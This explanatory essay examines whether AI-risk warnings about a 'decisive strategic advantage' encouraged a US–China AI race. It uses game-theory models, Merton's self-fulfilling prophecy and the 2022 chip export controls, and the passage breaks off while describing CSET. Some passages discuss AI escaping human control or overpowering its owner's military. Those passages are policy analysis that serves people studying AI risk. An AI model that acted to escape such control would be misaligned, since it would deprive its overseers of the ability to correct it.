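# Whether warnings of decisive AI advantage pushed governments to race

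## The accusation and what it would take to prove it

The United States and China have competed openly over artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, when China's government set out to become a world leader in the technology by 2030. American officials and companies soon began to describe AI development as a contest between states that one of them must win, which critics call the race framing. In the same years, a loose community of researchers, funders and advocates, many with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), warned that very advanced AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some members of this AI risk community also warned that whoever built such AI first might gain overwhelming and lasting power over everyone else. Critics, several of them from the same community, now say that this second warning helped persuade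 officials to race.

The strongest form of their accusation is that the people most afraid of uncontrolled AI helped create the conditions most likely to produce it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread through policy circles in Washington: human-level AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would dominate the rest for good. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu traces their spread in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On this account, officials who accepted all three ideas had little choice but to try to get there first and hold China back. China's leaders, who had mostly treated AI as a tool for the economy, then had a reason to start the programme that Americans feared. If they start it, Americans will take it as proof that the fear was justified.

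The accusation does not require that anyone wanted a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a catalogue of the dangers that worry the community, has a chapter on an "AI race" between nations and companies, which it treats as a danger because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. The accusers are not all outsiders with a grudge. Liu discloses that her outlet's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the foundations whose influence she describes.

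### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of it. People disagree about how long getting from one to the other would take, and much of the argument about races depends on the answer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project, which could belong to a company or a state, might get so far ahead that it gained advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The decisive-advantage claim is the affirmative answer, that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain such an advantage.

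*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind these warnings, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI. Progress then depends on how good a developer's existing systems are, so the leader improves fastest and a small gap grows until no rival can close it. The leader uses the same systems for cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to weaken a nuclear deterrent. It can then neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and stop anyone else from catching up.

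As Amadori and colleagues point out, all this assumes that the builders can control what they build. If they can't, a forecast of national triumph becomes a forecast of what the AI risk community calls loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. The two forecasts share nearly all their premises about how fast and how far AI will go, so a listener can absorb most of a warning about loss of control and come away expecting national triumph.

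The claim may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the main doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to steal the leader's secrets before its lead gives it much advantage.

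Critics often call the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. The American sociologist Robert Merton defined that phrase in a 1948 essay, using the example of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton insisted that the rumour must be false at first. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would simply have been correct. He also noticed that the prophet will cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

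Two beliefs could play the part of the rumour in the AI case. The decisive-advantage claim is about what a technology can do, and believing it does not make it true. The belief that China is racing to build superintelligence can fulfil itself, because if America races in response, the Chinese government may decide that it has to race as well. The decisive-advantage claim matters because it gives people a reason to act on the belief about China before they have checked it.

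A race can also start without any false belief. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, which became the standard account, that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The decisive-advantage claim describes an extreme case of the first condition, a lead against which no defence works. AI nearly meets the second even without that claim, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its owner intends. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of a takeover by the first state to reach superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, finds that the United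 States and China are already in a severe one, made worse by mistrust and misperception.

The last borrowed term is securitisation, from the scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. To securitise an issue is to present it as so grave a threat to somebody or something that it justifies exceptional measures by the state. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In 2023 many AI experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement described a threat to humanity, for which the obvious exceptional measures were a treaty or a halt. If the threat is instead to the nation, from a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, the obvious measure is a crash programme. The accusers think Washington made roughly this substitution.

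### How the worry began

The idea that a warning can do harm predates the quarrel about China. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can cause damage, including the attention hazard. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the definition: merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even when people already know the idea. Someone who wants power or wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.

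Because Bostrom's category covers true information, the accusation does not need the decisive-advantage claim to be false. If officials learned something accurate about the power of AI and sought that power as a result, the warning would still have made the world more dangerous. In a 2017 paper on promoting beneficial AI, the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that work on the subject had concentrated on rules and incentives for AI developers and paid too little attention to what the developers themselves wanted. He was concerned with laboratories, but his point also applies to defence ministries, because the effect of a warning depends on what its audience already wanted.

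Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, applied the worry to international politics. They wrote the paper in November 2017, when talk of a race for advantage in AI was becoming more common, in military contexts and beyond. They separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, a useful distinction because talk alone can do damage. A company that believes a rival is close behind will cut the same corners on safety whether or not the rival exists, and a government that has announced a race will find it awkward to propose joint rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw some basis for the talk, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced large ambitions. They asked what researchers should do in response, and how else people might describe AI development to encourage collaboration.

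The AI risk community had good reason to know about the paper's argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Cave ran a sister institute there, as the centre noted when it announced the paper's award. The paper shared the best-paper prize at a leading conference on AI and ethics, and the prize had a sponsor whose members included the world's leading AI firms.

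Ó hÉigeartaigh later hardened his view. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared as a book chapter in 2026, argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. The race to AGI that he did find was between companies, most of them based in the United States.

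In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, letting it consolidate its position indefinitely. The "dangerous fiction" of his title is that China is part of the contest, a belief that can be self-fulfilling. He also places little blame on his own colleagues, saying that many prominent promoters of the story stand to gain from it through investment, lighter regulation or influence. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on his chapter, likewise attribute much of the lobbying to the technology industry. The "dangerous fiction" argument is therefore not enough to show that the AI risk community in particular is to blame.

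### Three versions of the charge

People who say that AI safety advocates "started the race" can mean quite different things, and some are much easier to defend than others.

The boldest version of the accusation is that the AI risk community caused the race framing, but the dates count against it. In September 2018, *The Algorithms of August*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was already disputing the mainstream media's picture of the AI arms race as a faceoff between the United States and China. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a 2019 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, quoted him next to "mounting fears of a 'Sputnik moment'". Bostrom's book came out before any of this, so the dates do not strictly rule out the accusation. But its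 defenders would have to show that the people who began talking about a race took the idea from him, and China's 2017 AI plan is a simpler explanation.

A narrower version of the accusation is that the community gave an existing rivalry a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a defined end point, which is why nobody speaks of a race to have the largest GDP, and that losing a race to AGI is much less frightening if the winner does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Countries competed over electrification for decades, and the slower ones caught up or bought the technology. Security analysts made the comparison with electricity in 2018, when CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* said that AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than a nuclear device. *Counter considerations on AI arms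 races*, an essay on a forum the community uses, recalls that for most of the time people had spoken of an AI race, they did not necessarily mean a race to total world domination. By 2025 the Trump administration had a plan for "Winning the AI Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs described the government as treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

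So something changed between 2018 and 2025, and the decisive-advantage claim could explain it. But Putin's remark also complicates this version of the accusation, because he needed no theory of self-improving machines to say that the winner would rule the world.

In the most modest version of the accusation, others did the pushing and the community lent them respectability. Companies that want government contracts or lighter rules have their own reasons to invoke China, and officials can see that. Liu retells a story from the New Yorker in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. A similar story is harder to dismiss when scientists with nothing to sell are saying in public that AI could be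 as serious a risk as nuclear war. The phrase "safety co-option", from the title of *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), fits this suspicion well. Some outside critics go further. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, complains that talk of existential risk pulls governments' attention towards hypothetical systems and away from harms that AI does now. The claim about respectability is hard to prove because borrowed credibility, unlike a grant or a meeting, mostly leaves no record.

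### Four links and four tests

Whichever version one prefers, a self-fulfilling race needs four things to happen in order:

1. The decisive-advantage claim reaches officials who make policy.
2. Those officials act on it.
3. The rival, which in practice means China, responds to what they do.
4. The response seems to confirm the claim, and the next round begins.

The links correspond to the stages of Merton's bank run: depositors hear the rumour, they withdraw their money, the bank fails, and whoever spread the rumour feels vindicated. The fourth link involves a small confusion that helps sustain the cycle. A Chinese crash programme would show only that China was racing, not that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. But officials could easily take it as evidence of that advantage, reasoning that Beijing would not spend so much on a prize that did not exist.

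An argument that depends on four steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 24 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show how a person can find every step likely and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

The more careful accusers seem aware of this. Liu writes that the story of a race to decisive advantage has the "potential" to fulfil itself. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. They offer the first two links largely as history and the last two as a forecast. If the history is right and the forecast is wrong, the warnings will have changed American policy without creating a race between states. That would be a serious charge, but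 a smaller one than the usual accusation.

Showing that an idea influenced a policy is hard even when everyone involved is willing to talk. Four tests help: timing, contact, content and dependence.

For the idea of decisive strategic advantage to have caused a policy, it must have come first. Passing this timing test proves very little, since many ideas come before any given policy, but failing it nearly rules out the idea as a cause. The Biden administration imposed its broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, while Liu says the idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT. On those dates, it became popular too late to explain the original controls.

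The accusers can reply with the second test, contact, which is whether the people who made the decision had encountered the idea. Perhaps a few of them knew it well before it was fashionable. Jason Matheny, whom Liu names among the officials behind the controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That gave him an opportunity to encounter the idea, but it doesn't show that he had it in mind when he worked on chips, and officials meet many people whose advice they ignore.

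The content of a policy can also show signs of the idea. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, which is hard to imagine without some notion of AGI as a prize. By contrast, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is close to what a trade official might say about aircraft.

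Dependence is the most demanding test, because it asks whether the policy would weaken without the idea. Trump's White House offers something close to an experiment. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser there, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", yet the administration kept talking about a race and planning to win it, so the race framing there did not depend on agreement that AGI was near. Chip controls seem to depend more on the idea. Liu argues that the case for cutting off China's supply starts to weaken once AGI is no longer the goal, and Sacks did come to prefer that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. The test can therefore give one answer for general enthusiasm for racing and another for a particular policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh anticipated part of this difficulty when he wrote that officials who regard superintelligence as fantasy may still support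 some of the same measures as those who believe in it, simply to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology.

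## How belief in a winner-take-all prize can create a race

Some of the best-known members of the AI risk community saw the danger of a race early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper written the year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, modeled several teams competing to build the first true AI. It assumed that this AI would be extremely powerful and that a team could finish sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, teams under the worst conditions gave up safety entirely.

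### Teams that trade safety for speed

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

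Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The ceiling µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and cutting corners gains them little.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

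If every team picks the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and e is the difference between its own success and a rival's. Against that, there was a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The team stops trimming when gain and loss balance, at se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). Similar reasoning covers teams that know more:

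| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Holds while µ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability (Δ is the gap between the top two) | Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | e |

Beyond those limits, the risk is zero if teams know nothing and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if they know only their own capability. The last of the earlier formulas gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

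When µ = 1, two teams at full enmity face a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they know nobody's capability, and a 67 per cent chance if they know their own or everyone's. At half that enmity, the chance is zero if they know nobody's capability, 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if they know everyone's. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is at least 80 per cent whatever they know.

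In the model, enmity between teams never makes anyone safer, and adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because weak teams are then the ones that gamble, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. The modellers were surprised that knowledge could increase the danger, and called this an information hazard. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader whose spies report that a rival has nearly caught up has a reason to cut corners.

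There is still a case for openness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, murky period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because governments that can't tell what their rivals have are likely to miscalculate. She is worried about conflicts that start by mistake, and the 2013 model doesn't include conflict.

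Later models mostly support the finding about enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that learn over time and can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Wherever enmity had an effect, it raised the risk of disaster. In the model, a hostile state is especially dangerous when it is behind but close enough to win by cutting corners. A state far behind gives up, and one that has caught up has less need to take risks. This result counts against policies that aim to keep a hostile rival slightly behind.

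Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also backfire. If a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, although past a certain point further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, came closest to testing the decisive-advantage claim. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

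In the 2013 model the prize for winning is always 1, so the decisive-advantage claim can affect the race only through enmity (e). Someone who thinks the winner will rule the loser permanently has strong reason to set e close to 1. In the two-team example with no information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 without changing the technology increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent.

But the teams in the model are already racing, and none of them can decide to stay out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, noted that the model doesn't account for the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. It can explain why a race would be reckless, but explaining why there would be a race requires a model in which players can refuse to join.

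### Two states that can refuse

The following game is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning is worth W, seeing the rival win costs L, and a catastrophe costs each of them C = 100. The chance of catastrophe is r if one state races and R if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe, and two racers have equal chances. The payoffs are then:

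- racing alone: (1 − r)W − rC
- holding back while the rival races: −(1 − r)L − rC
- racing when both race: (1 − R)(W − L)/2 − RC

When W equals L, the possible gain and loss for two racers cancel out and only the danger is left. Three sets of numbers give three quite different situations:

| | W and L | r | R | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Small prize | 2 | 10% | 12% | −8.2 | −12 | −11.8 |
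| (b) Large prize, danger heeded | 10 | 10% | 12% | −1 | −12 | −19 |
| (c) Large prize, danger discounted | 10 | 5% | 10% | 4.5 | −10 | −14.5 |

With the small prize, a state does better by holding back, whether or not its rival races. A rival that races brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but joining in would make things slightly worse. So even a government that believed the most alarming reports about China would have no reason to race.

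When the prize is large and states take the danger into account, there are two stable outcomes. If both hold back, neither wants to race alone, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −1. If both race, neither wants to stop alone, because its payoff would fall from −12 to −19. Which outcome occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the rival races, the expected payoff is −12p − (1 − p) from racing and −19p from holding back, so racing is better once p passes 1/8. A government that puts the chance of China racing above 12.5 per cent will therefore race. China, seeing this, has good reason to race too, and both end up at −12 instead of 0.

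If the danger is discounted, racing is always better, so a government would race to collect the 4.5 even if it were certain that China would hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players' sensible individual choices leave both worse off. The two states end up at −10 even without a rumour.

Only case (b), where the prize is large and officials take the danger seriously, is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, because a false belief that China is racing can become true when officials act on it. If the prize is small, the belief doesn't change what officials do, and if they discount the danger, they would race even without the belief.

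The two halves of the AI risk community's warning, about the prize and about the danger, have different effects. Telling a government about the prize can move it from (a) to (b), even if its idea of the danger stays accurate. It also lowers the government's standard of proof for claims about the rival, so the government will act on weaker intelligence about China. With the risks at 10 and 12 per cent, a government that sets W and L at 5 will hold back until it thinks the rival is 69 per cent likely to race. If it sets them at 8, the threshold falls to 35 per cent, and at 10 it falls to 12.5 per cent.

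If officials believe in the prize but discount the danger, they move from (b) to (c). With W at 10, racing against a rival who holds back becomes attractive once they put r below about 9 per cent. If they ignore the danger completely, they expect two racers to break even, as they would if both held back, so a treaty looks pointless. Their beliefs don't change the true risks, so if those are the ones in (b), two governments that both think they are in (c) will expect −10 from the race and get −12.

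A race can start even if only one government makes this mistake. Suppose that American officials discount the danger and Chinese officials don't. The Americans race whatever they think about China. Chinese officials see that the Americans are certain to race, so they race too. American officials can then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, although their original mistake was to discount the danger.

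Abraham and colleagues model a closely related game. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates at the expense of safety, and if either accelerates, both bear the same expected loss from catastrophe. The outcome depends on how much accelerating against a cautious rival improves a country's odds of coming first, multiplied by the gap in value between first and second place. If this product exceeds the expected loss, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If it is lower, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, much as in (b).

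In Abraham and colleagues' game, a second racer adds no danger, so a country may as well join in. The game therefore has no counterpart to (a), which they list among the model's limitations. They also assume that the two countries see the risks and rewards the same way, which rules out one government making the mistake alone.

They then let AGI arrive at an unknown date, with both countries collecting ordinary returns from AI until it does. In this version, the belief that AGI is close, one of the ideas that Liu found spreading through Washington after ChatGPT, can itself undermine caution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the temptation to grab first place outweighs the danger by 4 points, and that caution earns 0.5 points more than acceleration in each year without AGI. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, caution is stable. At 20 per cent it isn't, because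 AGI will probably arrive before the extra returns from caution can make up for a lost prize. The result depends on caution earning more than acceleration until AGI arrives, and companies with products to sell may doubt that it does.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even if the premises of those who want to race are true. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if it defeated nuclear deterrence and if capabilities jumped suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress.

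If all that is true, a rival has good reason to stop the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which implies a race so close that neither country has a lead that would give it time to work on safety. Spying doesn't remove the problem, because the lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

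A state that escaped war would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to overpower every army on Earth could also overpower its owner's army. The sudden jump in capability that would give the state a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to work out how to control the AI.

The last danger is that an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

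In terms of the game, Katzke and Futerman argue that W and r rise together. Whatever makes the prize enormous also makes the attempt more dangerous, so nobody can consistently believe in a huge prize and a small risk. This is a strong objection to the thinking behind (c), but it doesn't show that racing is never worthwhile, because W could rise faster than r.

The argument about war is weaker. Attacking a nuclear power is extremely risky, and Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on China's leaders judging that a limited strike would stay limited. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly attacked, but players in a war game don't face real retaliation. The threat to democracy will deter a government only if the people making the decision mind having that much power.

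Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. They conclude that states could cooperate even if they couldn't verify each other's behaviour very well. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that the other will race.

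But (b) is also a trust dilemma, and its figure is 12.5 per cent. Mutual restraint beats a mutual race by a wide margin of 12 points in that game. Restraint is still fragile, because a player loses 7 points by wrongly trusting a rival and only 1 by wrongly suspecting one. Knowing that a situation is a trust dilemma is therefore not enough to determine how good verification has to be.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of the difficulty. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one with equally bad results if the United States holds back. A US government that cares only about survival will build the superintelligence.

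The result also depends on why states race. Katzke and Futerman assume that they race out of fear, so L is large and W is zero. Such a state has no incentive to race if its rival holds back, because it has nothing to gain. If it is also ambitious, a large enough W restores the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing do not seek expansion or hegemony, but they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hoping for lasting military superiority over rivals.

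Governments would also need a way to check that others were keeping to a treaty. Katzke and Futerman borrow a framework from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who hold that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the rest of the economy doesn't rely on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. Vaynman and Volpe have since applied their framework to AI broadly, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike and entangled. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. The disagreement is over whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from the other giant data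 centres that companies want to build.

### If the prize is real, and if it isn't

All of this leaves open whether the winner would in fact gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a writer at Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke also works, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good if the United States had one.
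- The United States could get there soon enough to justify the effort.
- Trying is its best option even after rivals react.

A person can accept the first two and reject the others, and most critics of racing concentrate on the last.

If the decisive-advantage claim is true, officials who act on it are right about the prize, and the outcome depends on its size. With the risks at 10 and 12 per cent, and W and L equal, restraint is always better when the prize is below about 2.2. Between 2.2 and 11.1 there are two stable outcomes, and a false belief about the rival can lead both states into the bad one. Above 11.1 racing is always better, even for a government that fully understands the danger. The warnings could therefore still have encouraged racing if officials had heard the whole message. A listener who thinks that permanent subjection would be about as bad as extinction will set L near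 100, and may well put W far above 11. Katzke and Futerman quote a contrary view from the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the atomic bomb that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

In that upper range, the race would be real, and no one's prediction would have created it. The AI risk community could be blamed only for drawing attention to a true and dangerous fact. States could still want a way out, because both would be better off if neither raced, but reassurance wouldn't be enough. They would need an agreement that changed the payoffs, with penalties for cheating. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is as good a reason to seek cooperation as to race, since a working agreement would also prevent that advantage.

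In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined one such bargain, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within certain limits.

If the winner-take-all claim is false but governments believe it, they will act as if it were true and run the full risk of catastrophe for a prize that doesn't exist. Mateusz describes several ways this could end. AI progress might stall, or the United States might gain a lead that falls short of dominance. Tensions might also build into something like the Cold War, with proxy conflicts and two heavily armed sides that don't dare to strike first. He also points out that being much stronger than its opponents did not get the United States what it wanted in Vietnam,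 Afghanistan or Iraq.

James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the claim, and his argument begins with how nuclear weapons changed war. Before 1945 a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy the cities without defeating the army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no American advantage in wealth or weaponry makes it safe to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. To dominate a nuclear rival, the owner of an AGI would have to either destroy all the rival's weapons in one blow or build a nearly perfect defence.

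Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could cheaply make the strike harder by adding decoys, randomizing its choices and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in a lake. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle bombs in, and Fearon notes that governments have had little success in keeping out drugs.

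He is also impatient with a style of argument he compares to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no countermeasure is ever good enough, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere. He adds that even then, racing to get these powers first wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with them. Katzke and Futerman agree with him on this.

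Fearon's case is good but has limits, several of which he acknowledges. It applies only to states whose nuclear forces are well designed to survive an attack. A leader in AGI might still dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons, or win a conventional war over territory that its nuclear rival didn't consider vital. He allows that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military communications could matter a great deal for a time, but says he doesn't know whether it is realistic. He has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, though he considers that possibility fanciful. He offers much of the rest as his best guess.

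His argument is strongest against the idea of a sudden knockout, because the submarines and hidden weapons already exist. It is weaker against a slow erosion of deterrence in which the defender keeps falling behind. But slow erosion would give rivals time to respond, and the case for racing depends on a sudden jump.

Even if Fearon is right, governments may race. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the next chapter of the same collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI's effects matters more for war and stability than the effects themselves. A government that expects AGI to let a rival defeat it in a single blow has a motive to attack first, whether or not such a blow is possible.

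The same point can also favour peace. Mueller thinks that China's leaders might not want to stop an American project. They might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and rely on being better at using them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that thinks this way sees little to gain from coming first and not much to lose from coming second. That puts it in (a), where holding back is the better choice even against a rival already racing.

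## People, grants and think tanks behind the 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most powerful American AI chips and the machines it needed to make its own. Critics who trace American policy to the AI risk community often start with these controls, because several officials who worked on them came from a think tank that the community's biggest funder had paid to set up. If anyone brought the decisive-advantage claim into government before ChatGPT made it fashionable, these officials probably did.

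The controls had two main parts. The first stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China without a licence, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lawfare, a website on national security law, pointed out that officials would refuse licences by default. The Trump administration had been softer, allowing some sales of older consumer technology to the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The second part restricted shipments of equipment for making advanced chips by American toolmakers, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research.

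Chips were a convenient target because they are harder to copy than software. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, traces it partly to "compute governance", an idea that began among AI safety researchers and holds that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. The essay also traces the policy to Washington's wider enthusiasm for choke points, technologies that a few countries supply and a rival can't easily replace. On this account, a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a worry about China.

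The AI risk community may have given officials both the idea that progress in AI depends on computing power and the separate idea that AI could confer a decisive advantage. A government that accepted only the first could still want to restrict chips.

### A commission and a think tank

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. According to Transformer's summary, the Commission's 2021 report had already recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, along with more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Liu describes the Commission as stacked with industry insiders, and companies like theirs stood to gain from the extra spending. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the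 export controls, since they cost American toolmakers sales.

None of those proposals depends on AGI, so a commissioner who expected AI only to improve missiles and intelligence analysis could have voted for all of them. But one commissioner, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford before running the US intelligence community's research agency. He was also the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

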